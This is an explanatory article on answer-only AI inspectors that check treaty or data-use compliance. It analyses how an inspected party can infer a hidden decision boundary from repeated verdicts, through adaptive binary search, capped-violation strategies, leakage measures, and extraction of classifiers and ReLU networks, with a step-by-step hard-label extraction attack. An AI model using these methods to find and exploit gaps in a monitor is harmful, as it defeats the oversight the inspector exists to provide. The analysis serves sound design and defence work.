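# What repeated verdicts reveal about an answer-only AI inspector

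## What an answer-only inspector is and what it keeps secret

An answer-only inspector is an AI system that examines private conduct or data and releases only a verdict on whether an agreed rule has been broken. The idea comes from verification, the study of how one party can check that another keeps its promises without seeing everything the other does. For example, two states might sign a treaty limiting how much computing power each may use to train AI models, or a company might promise a regulator that it never trains on customers' personal data. The side that made the promise usually holds records that would show whether it kept it, but has good reason to withhold them because they also contain military or commercial secrets. An answer-only inspector would read those records on the other side's behalf and return "violation" or "no violation".

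The inspected party (the state, company or AI system under examination) also learns the verdict. No inspector applies a rule perfectly, so a party that collects enough verdicts may work out where the inspector makes mistakes and shape its conduct so that violations pass inspection.

### A model in a sealed environment

In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing how much money they have. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, solves it by letting the parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs while learning nothing beyond the result. The method works in principle for any function, but someone has to specify the function formally first, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as "do these training logs show a prohibited experiment?"

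In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the trusted third party with a capable machine-learning model, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. In their version of the millionaires' problem, the two people agree on a model, a prompt (reply "first" if A is bigger than B, otherwise "second"), and limits on the inputs (32-bit integers) and outputs (only those two words). Each person submits a figure, and the model compares the two figures and returns one word.

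The environment must meet several conditions before anyone should rely on it. The model must be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between runs, so that no later user can extract an earlier user's data. The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed in advance, and users need a way to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be good enough at the task and behave as the parties expect. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate these conditions with an imaginary device, a model built into hardware that can output only a number from 1 to 10. The users compare the device with its blueprints by radiography, place it in a Faraday cage to block signals, and wipe it by cutting the power.

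No such device exists, and Shumailov and colleagues say that current technology achieves these properties only in part. The closest available technology is a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code it is running. The versions in graphics processors such as the H100 and H200 have no mechanism for statelessness, so operators have to rely on burdensome workarounds such as switching the machine off and on.

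The "auditor in a box", a 2026 prototype, runs an openly released language model inside a trusted execution environment on hardware of this general kind. The two parties negotiate and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the outputs and every step of the computation, including the prompts. They then send in their data, encrypted so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it. If anyone alters the code, the attestation no longer matches the plan.

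The last step of such a plan can be a filter, written in ordinary deterministic code with no model involved, that discards everything except a single yes or no. At most one bit then leaves through the output in each run, however badly the model inside behaves.

For recurring audits, an outside evaluator first gains access to a company's data and part of its codebase, decides which questions are worth asking, and turns one of them into an automatic check. The question could be whether the company has used a certain set of personal data in training, or whether it trains on the model's written-out reasoning. The check then runs in the box and might release one bit a week. The evaluator has to return from time to time to confirm that the check is still connected to the company's real systems, because even a correct answer is no evidence about records that were never put in the box. The current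 prototype runs example plans from end to end, but it is not ready for regular use.

An answer-only inspector gives a verdict and no reasons, whereas evaluators embedded in an AI company are there to share evidence and reasoned conclusions, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (The Tribune, *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). By mid-October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space and internal tools at Anthropic (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). OpenAI made a similar promise, but many safety researchers found the programme it announced in November far more limited (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't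 be enough*, 2026).

### Leakage in two directions

According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Software can avoid this risk in a way that a human inspector can't. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that programmers can write code that stores and transmits only what the job requires, and that all sides can inspect the code down to the byte.

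The one-bit limit is meant to bound how much of the inspected party's secret information reaches the other side. A check that releases one bit a week releases at most 52 bits in a year, about as much as six or seven typed characters. Sealed hardware alone would not set this bound, because a model inside a trusted execution environment can still give away sensitive inputs through its answers, as Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Unlike a one-bit answer, their own system's free-text answers can contain whole passages, so they have to train the model not to repeat sensitive ones and add a monitor that catches answers disclosing the same material in other words.

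However, the limit only caps how much information leaves, and doesn't control what the bit means. A dishonest model could search the records for a particular training technique and raise a false alarm whenever it found it, so "violation" would reveal a trade secret to anyone who knew the code. The limit also covers only the official output. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to learn about the contents of a trusted execution environment from side-channels such as the time a computation takes.

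Information also leaks from the inspector to the inspected party, and that leak is the subject here. Harack notes that the inspector may have secrets too. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A party that knows the tests in detail can "teach to the test", producing results that comply with the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. He proposes mutual privacy, in which secret tests run on secret data and neither side sees the other's material. The nonprofit OpenMined has demonstrated the principle with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using code that the participants could inspect and then run on private data from more than one organisation.

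Mutual privacy hides the text of the tests but cannot hide the results, because the scheme exists to deliver them. Each result is a small piece of evidence about how the inspector judges, and the one-bit limit protects against this less than it may seem to. Fifty-two bits would tell an outsider almost nothing about a company's training logs, but they could be enough for an inspected party to work out where the inspector sets a single threshold.

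Statelessness makes matters worse in one respect, because a model that retains nothing between runs cannot detect that this week's submission is a slight variation on last week's, while the inspected party can keep every verdict it receives. Any record of past attempts has to be kept outside the model, as in the proposal for an auditor in a box, which includes a public ledger of appeals against verdicts.

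In their basic form, neither of the two designs keeps the inspector's judgement secret. Both parties agree on the model and the prompt, and if the model is open, either of them can run a copy offline and practise against it. Leakage through verdicts becomes a separate problem only when something is hidden from the inspected party, such as the model's weights, part of the prompt, or a numerical threshold. An analysis of leakage therefore has to assume that something is hidden, although some argue that the whole standard should be public.

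### Rule, boundary and gap

The *agreed rule* is the published standard of conduct that the inspector is meant to apply. The *decision boundary* is the line between the conduct the inspector actually flags and the conduct it passes. In a perfect inspector, this boundary would match the agreed rule. A *gap* is conduct that breaks the rule but that the inspector passes. If R is the set of all conduct that breaks the rule and B is the set of all conduct the inspector flags, the gaps are the members of R outside B, written R \ B.

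The boundary an inspector applies can differ from the written rule for ordinary reasons. Shumailov and colleagues concede that nobody can fully prove a model-based inspector correct, because human language is often too imprecise to translate into a mathematical function. If a treaty bans "military" training runs, the model must classify many borderline cases, and it will classify some of them differently than the drafters would have. Numerical rules avoid that problem, but the inspector has to estimate the number, perhaps from power records or job logs, and its estimate will have some error.

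Designers also shift the boundary on purpose. The makers of the auditor in a box favour an inspector that flags too much, because a wrongly flagged party can appeal and produce evidence to clear itself. Between two rival states, a false accusation might do serious damage, so the designers of a treaty inspector could reasonably prefer one that flags too little. It would raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

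Leakage does harm only if it reveals to the inspected party where the inspector is more lenient than the rule. The party can then break the rule at that spot and still receive a verdict of "no violation". If the inspector's boundary matches the rule, a party that reconstructs the whole boundary from verdicts learns only what the treaty already states. If the inspector is too strict and flags some conduct that the rule allows, a party that discovers this can avoid the false alarms. It may resent giving up things it was entitled to do, but no forbidden conduct gets through as a result.

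So the total amount a party learns about the boundary is a poor measure of the damage. One party could map the strict side of an inspector in fine detail and be no better able to cheat, while another could find a wide gap by chance after a few verdicts. The party also has to be able to use the gap. The leak does the other side little harm if the only conduct that slips through has no value to the party, or if the party cannot control its conduct precisely enough to stay inside the gap.

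### A worked example with 64 thresholds

In a deliberately simple example, two states agree that neither may run more than 100 units of undeclared computing. An answer-only inspector examines one state's records and flags any amount at or above a hidden threshold, which is equally likely to be any of the 64 whole numbers from 101 to 164. The inspected state knows the rule, the range and that every value in the range is equally likely, but not the threshold itself. Computing is measured in whole units. The threshold stays the same across inspections and the inspector makes no random errors, so the same amount always receives the same verdict.

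The inspector in this example can be too lenient but never too strict, because it always passes 100 units or fewer. If the threshold is 130, the gap consists of the 29 amounts from 101 to 129, which break the agreed rule but pass inspection. If the threshold is 164, the gap contains 63 amounts. Only a threshold of 101 leaves no gap, because it matches the agreed rule exactly.

| Hidden threshold | Amounts that break the rule and pass | Size of the gap |
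|---|---|---|
| 101 | none | 0 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 |
| 130 | 101 to 129 | 29 |
| 164 | 101 to 163 | 63 |

A *query* is one piece of conduct or data on which the inspected party obtains a verdict. In the example, it is a single amount of undeclared computing. The state might run that amount and wait for the inspection, or it might give the inspector records falsified to show that amount. Either way, it learns the same thing about the threshold. The *transcript* is the full record of queries and verdicts that the party has seen. With a threshold of 130, a transcript of two entries could show that 150 units received "violation" and 120 units received "no violation".

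A party is *adaptive* if it chooses each query based on earlier verdicts. For example, a state is adaptive if it tries 120 units because the inspector flagged 150, but not if it works through a list of amounts fixed in advance. Duddu and He test their own system against adaptive adversaries, who know the defence and use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. They treat this as the worst case, reasoning that a defence that survives it should also survive the weaker attacks that occur in practice. The assumption suits a state with years of inspections ahead of it, which can study each verdict before it arranges the next query.

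Real conduct rarely reduces to one number, and a language model that reads training logs has a far more complicated boundary than a single threshold. The example also doesn't specify the consequences of a "violation" verdict. If each one brings sanctions, a state will hesitate to try 150 units just to see the verdict.

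## How much a verdict reveals

Before the first inspection, the state in the example knows only that the threshold is one of 64 equally likely values, and each verdict can rule some of them out. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

### Entropy and the thresholds still possible

The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If a secret takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

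H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

The term log₂(1/p(x)) is large for unlikely values, and the sum averages it over the secret's possible values. When all N values are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ N, so 64 equally likely thresholds have an entropy of 6 bits. An uneven distribution has less entropy. If the state believed the designers like round numbers, it might give a threshold of 110 a probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 63. The entropy would then be about 4 bits.

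As verdicts come in, the state can keep a list, called the consistent set, of every threshold that would have produced exactly the transcript it has seen. The set starts with all 64 thresholds, and each verdict either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged.

A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. If the state assigns probability p to "violation", the entropy of the verdict is p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)), which peaks at 1 when p is one half and falls to 0 when the state already knows the answer. If the inspector makes no random errors, the state is uncertain about the verdict only because it is uncertain about the boundary, so the verdict's entropy equals the average amount by which the verdict reduces the state's uncertainty about the boundary. With random errors, part of the entropy would come from noise and the state would learn less. A third possible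 answer, such as "unclear", would raise the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The ceiling leads to a lower bound on the number of inspections. An adaptive party's plan fixes its first query, and each later query depends only on the verdicts so far, so T verdicts can produce at most 2^T different transcripts. The party cannot distinguish boundaries that produce the same transcript, so identifying any one of N boundaries requires 2^T ≥ N, or at least log₂ N verdicts, however it chooses its queries.

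*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same count to a problem in statistics. Analysts often test one idea after another on a single reserved sample and fit their conclusions to its quirks. If b bits are enough to describe all the results so far, the next step of the analysis can depend on the sample in at most 2^b ways, which limits this overfitting.

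### Solving the 64-threshold example

The lower bound for the example is log₂ 64 = 6 verdicts. A state can reach it by always trying the amount that splits the consistent set in half. If the hidden threshold is 130, the search runs as follows.

| Amount tried | Verdict | Thresholds still possible | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the first query) | | 101 to 164 | 64 |
| 132 | violation | 101 to 132 | 32 |
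| 116 | no violation | 117 to 132 | 16 |
| 124 | no violation | 125 to 132 | 8 |
| 128 | no violation | 129 to 132 | 4 |
| 130 | violation | 129 to 130 | 2 |
| 129 | no violation | 130 | 1 |

With one verdict a week, the state knows the threshold after six weeks. The same search appears in University of Liège lecture slides as "the game of sixty-three", in which six yes-or-no questions identify a number and each answer gives exactly one bit.

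The speed comes from choosing each amount after seeing the earlier verdicts. A state that had to submit a fixed list in advance would need 63 amounts, because each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives different verdicts on only one amount. For example, thresholds of 129 and 130 differ only on a query of 129.

An adversary needs few extra queries to find a threshold on a finer scale. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score falls below a hidden threshold. An adversary who chooses each query based on the previous answer can search for the threshold using only the accept and reject answers, and each answer halves the remaining error. Ten answers locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the scale, and twenty to within about a millionth.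 Boundaries that depend on many features take more queries to copy.

### Lawful and unlawful queries

Only the best possible query reaches the one-bit ceiling, and most conduct reveals less. In the example, a query at 100 units or fewer reveals nothing, because it is allowed under all 64 possible thresholds. A query at 101 draws "violation" only if the threshold is exactly 101, a 1/64 chance. That verdict would reveal all 6 bits, but in the other 63 cases the state learns about 0.02 bits, so the average is about 0.12 bits. A query at 116, which is a violation under a quarter of the thresholds, reveals 0.81 bits on average, and only the midpoint of 132 reveals a full bit.

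The Liège slides also include a game comparable to the query at 101. The player looks for a submarine hidden in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. The first shot hits with probability 1/64, and a miss rules out one square.

A state that stays within the limit therefore receives clean verdicts for years without learning anything about the threshold. To learn about it, the state has to exceed the limit or falsify its records to show that it did.

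This changes if the inspector sometimes flags lawful conduct by mistake. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any of the 128 whole numbers from 37 to 164. Half of these are at or below the legal limit of 100 units, so the inspector may now be either too strict or too lenient. The state's uncertainty rises to 7 bits, and a query at 100 units, which is legal, reveals one of them and leaves six, whatever the verdict. A verdict of "no violation" means that the threshold is 101 or higher, which puts the state back in the original example and makes a gap almost certain (63 chances in 64). A verdict of "violation" means that the inspector is too strict and has no gap. In that case, the state can resolve the remaining six bits with lawful queries, but it learns only which false alarms to expect.

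So a lawful party can discover without risk that a gap exists, though in this example it still has to break the rule to find out how wide the gap is. Verdicts from a more complicated inspector may reveal more. If the same flaw made the inspector flag some lawful conduct and miss some violations, verdicts on lawful conduct could help a party guess which violations the inspector misses.

### When the party can afford only a few violations

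The state received two "violation" verdicts in the fast search in the table. With a threshold of 101 it would have received six, which may be more than it can risk.

Let k be the number of violation verdicts that the state can afford in T inspections. Once it has used them up, it tries only amounts that it knows will pass. Its transcript is then a string of T verdicts containing at most k violations. Exactly one such string has no violations, T strings have one, and C(T,i) strings have i, where C(T,i) = T!/(i!(T − i)!) is the number of ways to choose i places out of T. The number of possible transcripts is at most

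C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,k).

This sum replaces 2^T in the earlier argument, and the state can single out one of N boundaries only if the sum is at least N.

For a single threshold, the state can achieve the bound. Let M(T,k) be the largest number of thresholds it can tell apart with T inspections if it can tolerate at most k violations. The first query leaves T − 1 inspections, with k − 1 tolerable violations left if the verdict is "violation" and k if the query passes. So M(T,k) = M(T − 1, k − 1) + M(T − 1, k), whose solution is the sum above. The same recurrence solves the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, given k eggs and T drops.

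| Violations the state can afford | Inspections needed for 64 thresholds | Thresholds it could tell apart in that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 64 |
| 2 | 11 | 67 |
| 3 | 7 | 64 |
| no cap | 6 | 64 |

If the state is limited to one violation, it has to climb one unit at a time from 101 until the inspector flags it. This takes 63 inspections at worst and about 32 on average. With two violations, it can start with larger steps. It tries 111, 121, 130 and so on, making each step one unit shorter than the last. After the first violation, it goes back and tests the values it skipped in the last step, one unit at a time. At one inspection a week, the worst case falls from more than a year to 11 weeks. Beyond that the cap hardly matters, since a third violation lowers the worst case to 7 inspections and unlimited violations lower it only to 6.

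The cap makes a much larger difference to the total over a long series of inspections. A thousand verdicts could in principle carry 1,000 bits. If the party can commit at most three violations, there are 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 possible transcripts, or about 167 million, which is about 27 bits. A limit of ten violations would allow about 78 bits. Nearly all of the information is in the timing of the violations, and each violation adds roughly the number of bits needed to state its position in the series.

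Dwork and colleagues build a method called SparseValidate on the same idea. An analyst can ask any yes-or-no question about the reserved data, and as long as the exceptional answer is rare, the whole exchange can be described briefly and reveals little about the data. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Blum and Hardt also used the length of the transcript to analyse a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly see scores computed on the same hidden data. Similarly, in the sparse vector technique from differential privacy, only one kind of answer adds to the privacy loss.

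The cap protects an inspector's secret less than the drop from 1,000 bits to 27 suggests. Twenty-seven bits is more than four times what the 64-threshold example requires, so the cap protects a secret only if the boundary is complicated enough for 27 bits to be a small part of it. The count also assumes that every "violation" verdict penalizes the party. If the inspector wrongly flags lawful conduct and the party clears itself on appeal, the party has learned something with little penalty, and the verdict should not count towards k. An inspector with a generous appeals process may therefore reveal much more than the formula's limit, although most of the extra information will concern the places where the inspector is too strict.

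### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Computer scientists study the same problem in programs under the name of quantitative information flow. Many programs cannot avoid revealing something about a secret. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else, and an election system must publish a tally that depends on individual votes. Researchers try to measure such leaks so that engineers can decide which ones to tolerate.

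*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) applies this approach to an attacker who sends messages to a device containing a fixed secret key and observes, for example, how long each reply takes. Each message divides the possible keys into groups, with keys in the same group producing the same observation, so the observation reveals which group contains the real key. In an example with four keys, the attacker can separate key 1 from the others, key 4 from the others, or keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4. The attacker can identify any of the four keys in two steps by starting with the even split and choosing the second message based on the result.

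Köpf and Basin's main result is a curve of the attacker's expected remaining uncertainty after n steps of the best possible attack. For the 64 thresholds, this curve is 6 − n bits. They also measure uncertainty as the average number of guesses needed to name the secret, which in the example falls from 32.5 before the first verdict to 16.5 after one and 8.5 after two. Their model assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how each possible key would behave. An inspected party would rarely have such a list of every boundary that a language model might apply, so the curve describes a worst case.

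The average can hide a serious risk, as Smith (2009) showed in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* with two short programs. Both take a 64-bit secret number, with all values equally likely. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The second leaks more by the Shannon measure, 9 bits against about 8.2. But an attacker who sees the first program's output learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's has a one in 2^55 chance of guessing it.

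Smith's alternative starts from vulnerability, the probability V that the attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and the leak is the amount by which min-entropy falls. The state that gave a threshold of 110 a probability of one half had about 4 bits of Shannon entropy but only 1 bit of min-entropy, because guessing 110 would be right half the time.

Smith proves that if an inspector makes no random errors and all values of the secret are equally likely, the leak equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The output here is the transcript, so the number of transcripts with at most k violations also limits the chance of a correct guess. If a boundary is equally likely to be any of 2^40 possibilities, a party that can tolerate at most three violations in 1,000 inspections has at most about a 1 in 6,600 chance of naming the right one.

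Smith acknowledges that this measure also has a limitation. Testing whether a password equals a guess and testing whether a number is larger than a guess each leak one bit, because each test has two possible answers. But n password guesses can sort the possibilities into only n + 1 groups, while n comparisons can sort them into 2^n. The state that climbs one unit at a time is like the password guesser, and the state that tries midpoints is like someone making comparisons. Adding up the scores of single verdicts can therefore mislead, so an analyst should measure the whole series.

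A third measure, max-information, is based on the most revealing answer that a query could receive. Dwork and colleagues define it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer can raise the probability of any value of the secret. The three measures agree for lawful queries and for the midpoint, but differ for amounts near the ends of the range.

| Amount tried | Average leakage (bits) | One-guess leakage (bits) | Max-information (bits) |
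|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.12 | 1 | 6 |
| 132 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 163 | 0.12 | 1 | 6 |

### What the bits are worth to a cheat

The queries at 101 and 163 have identical scores on all three measures, and the most revealing answer to each delivers 6 bits, but those two answers mean opposite things. A state that gets "violation" at 101 learns that the inspector has no gap, while one that gets "no violation" at 163 learns that the threshold is 164 and that it can run 63 units over the limit undetected.

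To tell them apart, an analyst has to ask what the party could do with the answer. Later work in quantitative information flow generalises Smith's measure in this way. The generalised measure, called g-leakage, uses a function g that assigns a payoff to each action the attacker might take for each value of the secret. The leak is how much the answer raises the best payoff the attacker can expect.

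Suppose that the state gains one point for each unit over the limit that passes and loses 64 points for a "violation" verdict. Before any inspection, the state does best to comply, since running j units over the limit has an expected payoff of −j²/64. Suppose it then makes one query at the midpoint, 132 units. If 132 units pass, the state can run 32 units over the limit in every later period without risk, and if they do not, it goes back to complying. Its later payoff rises on average from 0 to 16 points a period. Knowing the threshold exactly would raise it to 31.5, so the first of the six bits is worth slightly more than the other five together. The state loses 16 points on average by making the query, which it recovers on average in one later period.

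A party that will settle for a good result rather than the best one needs even fewer verdicts. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies attackers who make small changes to inputs so that a classifier mislabels them. An attack counts as successful if it causes at least half the errors that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. If no single way of changing the inputs succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of κ needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries. The bound again comes from counting transcripts, since n verdicts can lead to at most 2^n different attacks and each works against at most a share s of the classifiers.

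With a failure rate of 1%, the bound is 20 queries if the best fixed attack works against one classifier in a million, but only one query if it works against half of them. In the threshold example, a state content with half of the available excess needs to consider only seven amounts (0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 units over the limit). Whatever the threshold is, one of them will be good enough, and three verdicts are enough to find it. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that high-entropy boundaries are safer against attackers with few queries. But their bound depends on how many different attacks the attacker would need, and one is enough if a complicated boundary has an obvious hole.

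An inspector with two kinds of secret is a harder case for any measure in bits. Suppose there are 20 kinds of lawful computing job, such as weather forecasting and drug discovery, and each independently has a 50% chance of being a kind the inspector wrongly flags. The inspector also has a hidden setting, equally likely to be on or off, that determines whether it counts computing rented abroad. The false alarms account for 20 bits of uncertainty and the setting for one.

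One state submits a lawful job of each kind and learns all 20 bits. By Smith's measure, this multiplies its chance of guessing the inspector's complete configuration by about a million, but it doesn't help the state break the rule. A second state exceeds the limit once with rented computing and learns one bit, which only doubles its chance of guessing the configuration. If the verdict is "no violation", however, it can run as much undeclared computing abroad as it can pay for. The first leak is 20 times larger by both the Shannon measure and Smith's, even though only the second can produce a payoff from undetected violations and may defeat the treaty.

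A measure based on payoffs works in this case, but the designer has to know which violations the other side would value, and states have good reason to hide that. Limits in bits don't require this knowledge, so they are easier to write into an agreement. However, they cannot ensure that the bits a party obtains are harmless. A single verdict is enough to confirm a large gap, so the designer still has to search for such gaps before the inspector enters service.

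## Copying the decision boundary from verdicts

An inspected party can also use its transcript to build a working copy of the inspector, a technique researchers call model extraction. The party can privately test thousands of planned violations on the copy and submit to the real inspector only one that the copy passes. The other side never sees the failed attempts. The number of real verdicts the party needs to build the copy depends on what the copy has to match and how freely the party can choose its queries.

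### What a copy has to match

One possible aim in copying a model is to get correct answers. A company that wants a useful product has no interest in reproducing a rival's mistakes. For example, Gaikwad cites Anthropic's February 2026 claim that three competing laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to transfer Claude's abilities to their own models. An inspected party gains nothing from pursuing this aim, because the agreed rule defines the correct verdicts and the party has already read it.

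It needs fidelity instead, the share of ordinary cases on which the copy and the inspector give the same verdict. The remaining share is the copy's error, written α:

α = Pr[copy(x) ≠ inspector(x)], where x is a randomly drawn ordinary case.

A low α can be misleading. Suppose the inspector departs from the agreed rule in 1% of ordinary cases. The published rule is then already a copy with 1% error, and the party has it before the first inspection. Another copy is a better overall guide than the rule only if its error is below 1%, and even then its remaining errors may fall in the very cases where the inspector departs from the rule.

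The strictest target is the inspector's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines functionally equivalent extraction as producing a copy that gives the same raw output as the original on every possible input. Verdicts alone cannot fully determine the parameters, since doubling all of a network's final scores changes none of its labels. But a party that recovers the parameters up to changes like this, which leave every label the same, has a copy that matches the inspector's verdicts on every input, including those in the gap.

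### How many verdicts a boundary takes

Suppose the inspector turns each case into d numbers, called features, and flags the case if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≥ t,

where the weights w and the threshold t are secret. This is a linear boundary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict, so there are d unknowns, and d well-spread points on the boundary are enough to find them.

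To find one such point, the party takes a case that the inspector flags and a case that it passes, and searches the line between them by halving, as the state did with the 64 thresholds. After log₂(1/α) verdicts, it knows the crossing point to within a fraction α of the original distance. Doing this along d different lines takes about

d · log₂(1/α)

verdicts. With 68 features and an error of about one in a thousand, that is roughly 680 verdicts. Reducing the error to one in a million takes only another 680.

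No method can do much better in general. Fixing d unknowns to within α means picking out one of about (1/α)^d boundaries, which takes at least about log₂((1/α)^d) = d · log₂(1/α) verdicts. The same argument, counting possible transcripts, gave the minimum of six verdicts for the 64 thresholds.

The estimate assumes that the party can construct any case, including one halfway between two real cases, and that the same case always gets the same verdict. It also assumes that ordinary cases don't cluster along the boundary, where a small error in placing the boundary would affect many of them. Gaikwad gives the same rate, apart from smaller factors, for linear boundaries when ordinary cases follow a log-concave distribution, such as the bell curve.

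A party that cannot choose its queries learns much more slowly. To place a threshold on a single scale to within α, it needs a case that falls that close, which takes around 1/α random cases. With d unknowns it needs about d/α, or 68,000 verdicts where chosen queries needed 680. In the 64-threshold example, a state with amounts drawn at random from the range would need 96 inspections on average for most thresholds, because both the highest amount that passes and the lowest that fails must come up.

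Most boundaries are not linear, so learning theory uses a more general measure of flexibility than the number of features, called the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the possible boundaries can sort into "flag" and "pass" in every combination. For a single threshold it is 1, because any one amount could receive either verdict, but no threshold flags the smaller of two amounts and passes the larger. For linear boundaries over d features it is d + 1.

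Two families of inspectors can have the same VC dimension but differ greatly in how much a party gains by choosing its queries. For example, inspectors in one family might have a threshold at one of 1,000 positions, while those in another flag every violation except those disguised as one of 1,000 equally common kinds of computing job. Both families have a VC dimension of 1. Binary search finds the threshold in ten verdicts, but finding the exempt kind of job takes about 500 on average and 999 at worst, because each verdict of "violation" rules out only one kind.

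The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this difference. For a given r, some possible boundaries differ from the true one on at most a share r of ordinary cases. The share of cases on which at least one of these boundaries differs from the true one, divided by r, gives a ratio, and θ is the largest such ratio for any r of at least α. With a threshold on an even scale, boundaries within r of the true one differ from it only in a strip of width 2r, so θ is 2. With the exempt job, any two possible inspectors differ on only two kinds of job, or 0.2% of cases, but together the alternatives differ from the true inspector on every kind, so θ is 1/0.002, or 500.

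Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In one standard method, the learner requests labels only for cases on which the remaining candidates disagree. This takes about d · θ · log(1/α) labels, where d is now the VC dimension. Since θ can be as large as 1/α, the worst case is no better than random querying.

Gaikwad argues that this worst case applies even to a party that can query anything. However, the proof assumes that a rare case is queried only about as often as it occurs in ordinary traffic, and a party that can fabricate the case does not have to wait for it. The proof is therefore more convincing for parties that cannot choose their queries. Still, the exempt job shows that choosing queries freely sometimes helps very little.

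An inspected party would most like to find a narrow gap in an otherwise strict inspector, like the one in that example. If all the cases are violations, a copy that flags everything has an error of only 0.1% and can be built without seeing any verdicts, but it doesn't show which violations the inspector misses.

### Measurements on linear classifiers

Early work on extraction often used more than a bare label. Gaikwad credits Tramèr and colleagues (2016) with showing that confidence scores reduce extraction to solving equations. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, assigns each case a probability p of being a violation, with log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d − t. Each published probability gives one exact equation, so 69 of them are enough for 68 features. A bare verdict gives only the direction of an inequality. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) explored the link between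 extraction and active learning, which offers ways to learn as much as possible from such limited answers.

Gaikwad measured how closely an attacker can copy a model using only its labels. The original and the copy were both logistic regressions, and the original predicted income from 68 features of Californian survey data from 2018. The attacker queried records at random in one version and used ActiveThief in the other, a published method that picks the records its current copy is least certain about. The errors are averages over 20 runs.

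| Verdicts | Error with random queries | Error with active queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Choosing which records to query (active querying) hardly helped with 50 verdicts, fewer than the number of features, probably because a copy made from so few verdicts poorly predicts which records lie near the boundary. Its advantage over random querying grew to a factor of 4 at 1,000 verdicts and 25 at 5,000. Random querying needed about 5,000 verdicts to match active querying with 1,000.

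ActiveThief still needs noticeably more verdicts than the theoretical rate of d · log₂(1/α), which gives about 500 for an error of 0.6% and about 840 for 0.02%. Constant factors make this comparison rough, but an attacker that could construct its own cases on the boundary might need considerably fewer verdicts than the table shows.

The original model predicts income correctly for 78.6% of people, so a copy that disagrees with it on 0.6% of records must repeat at least 97% of the original's mistakes, which are what an inspected party wants to find.

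Gaikwad also tested random queries on six tasks with images or text. Halving the error took about 2.4 times as many queries on the income task and almost nine times as many on the slowest task, telling T-shirts from pullovers in small images. All the originals and copies were logistic regressions, so the attacker always knew what kind of boundary to look for.

### Recovering a network's parameters from its labels

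Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, but one common type, the ReLU network, has a structure that an attacker can exploit. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Its decision boundary is therefore made of flat pieces, joined at bends where some neuron switches.

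Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use these bends to recover the parameters. "Hard-label" means that the attacker sees only the network's final answer. The attack, which they presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, works as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and halve the distance between them until the boundary is found.
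2. Follow the flat piece of boundary until it bends, and measure its tilt on both sides of the bend.
3. Collect many bends and group those that the same neuron causes. Together they reveal the neuron's weights, except for their overall scale and sign.
4. Work out the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active.
5. Once the first layer of neurons is known, compute what it passes to the second layer and repeat the process there.

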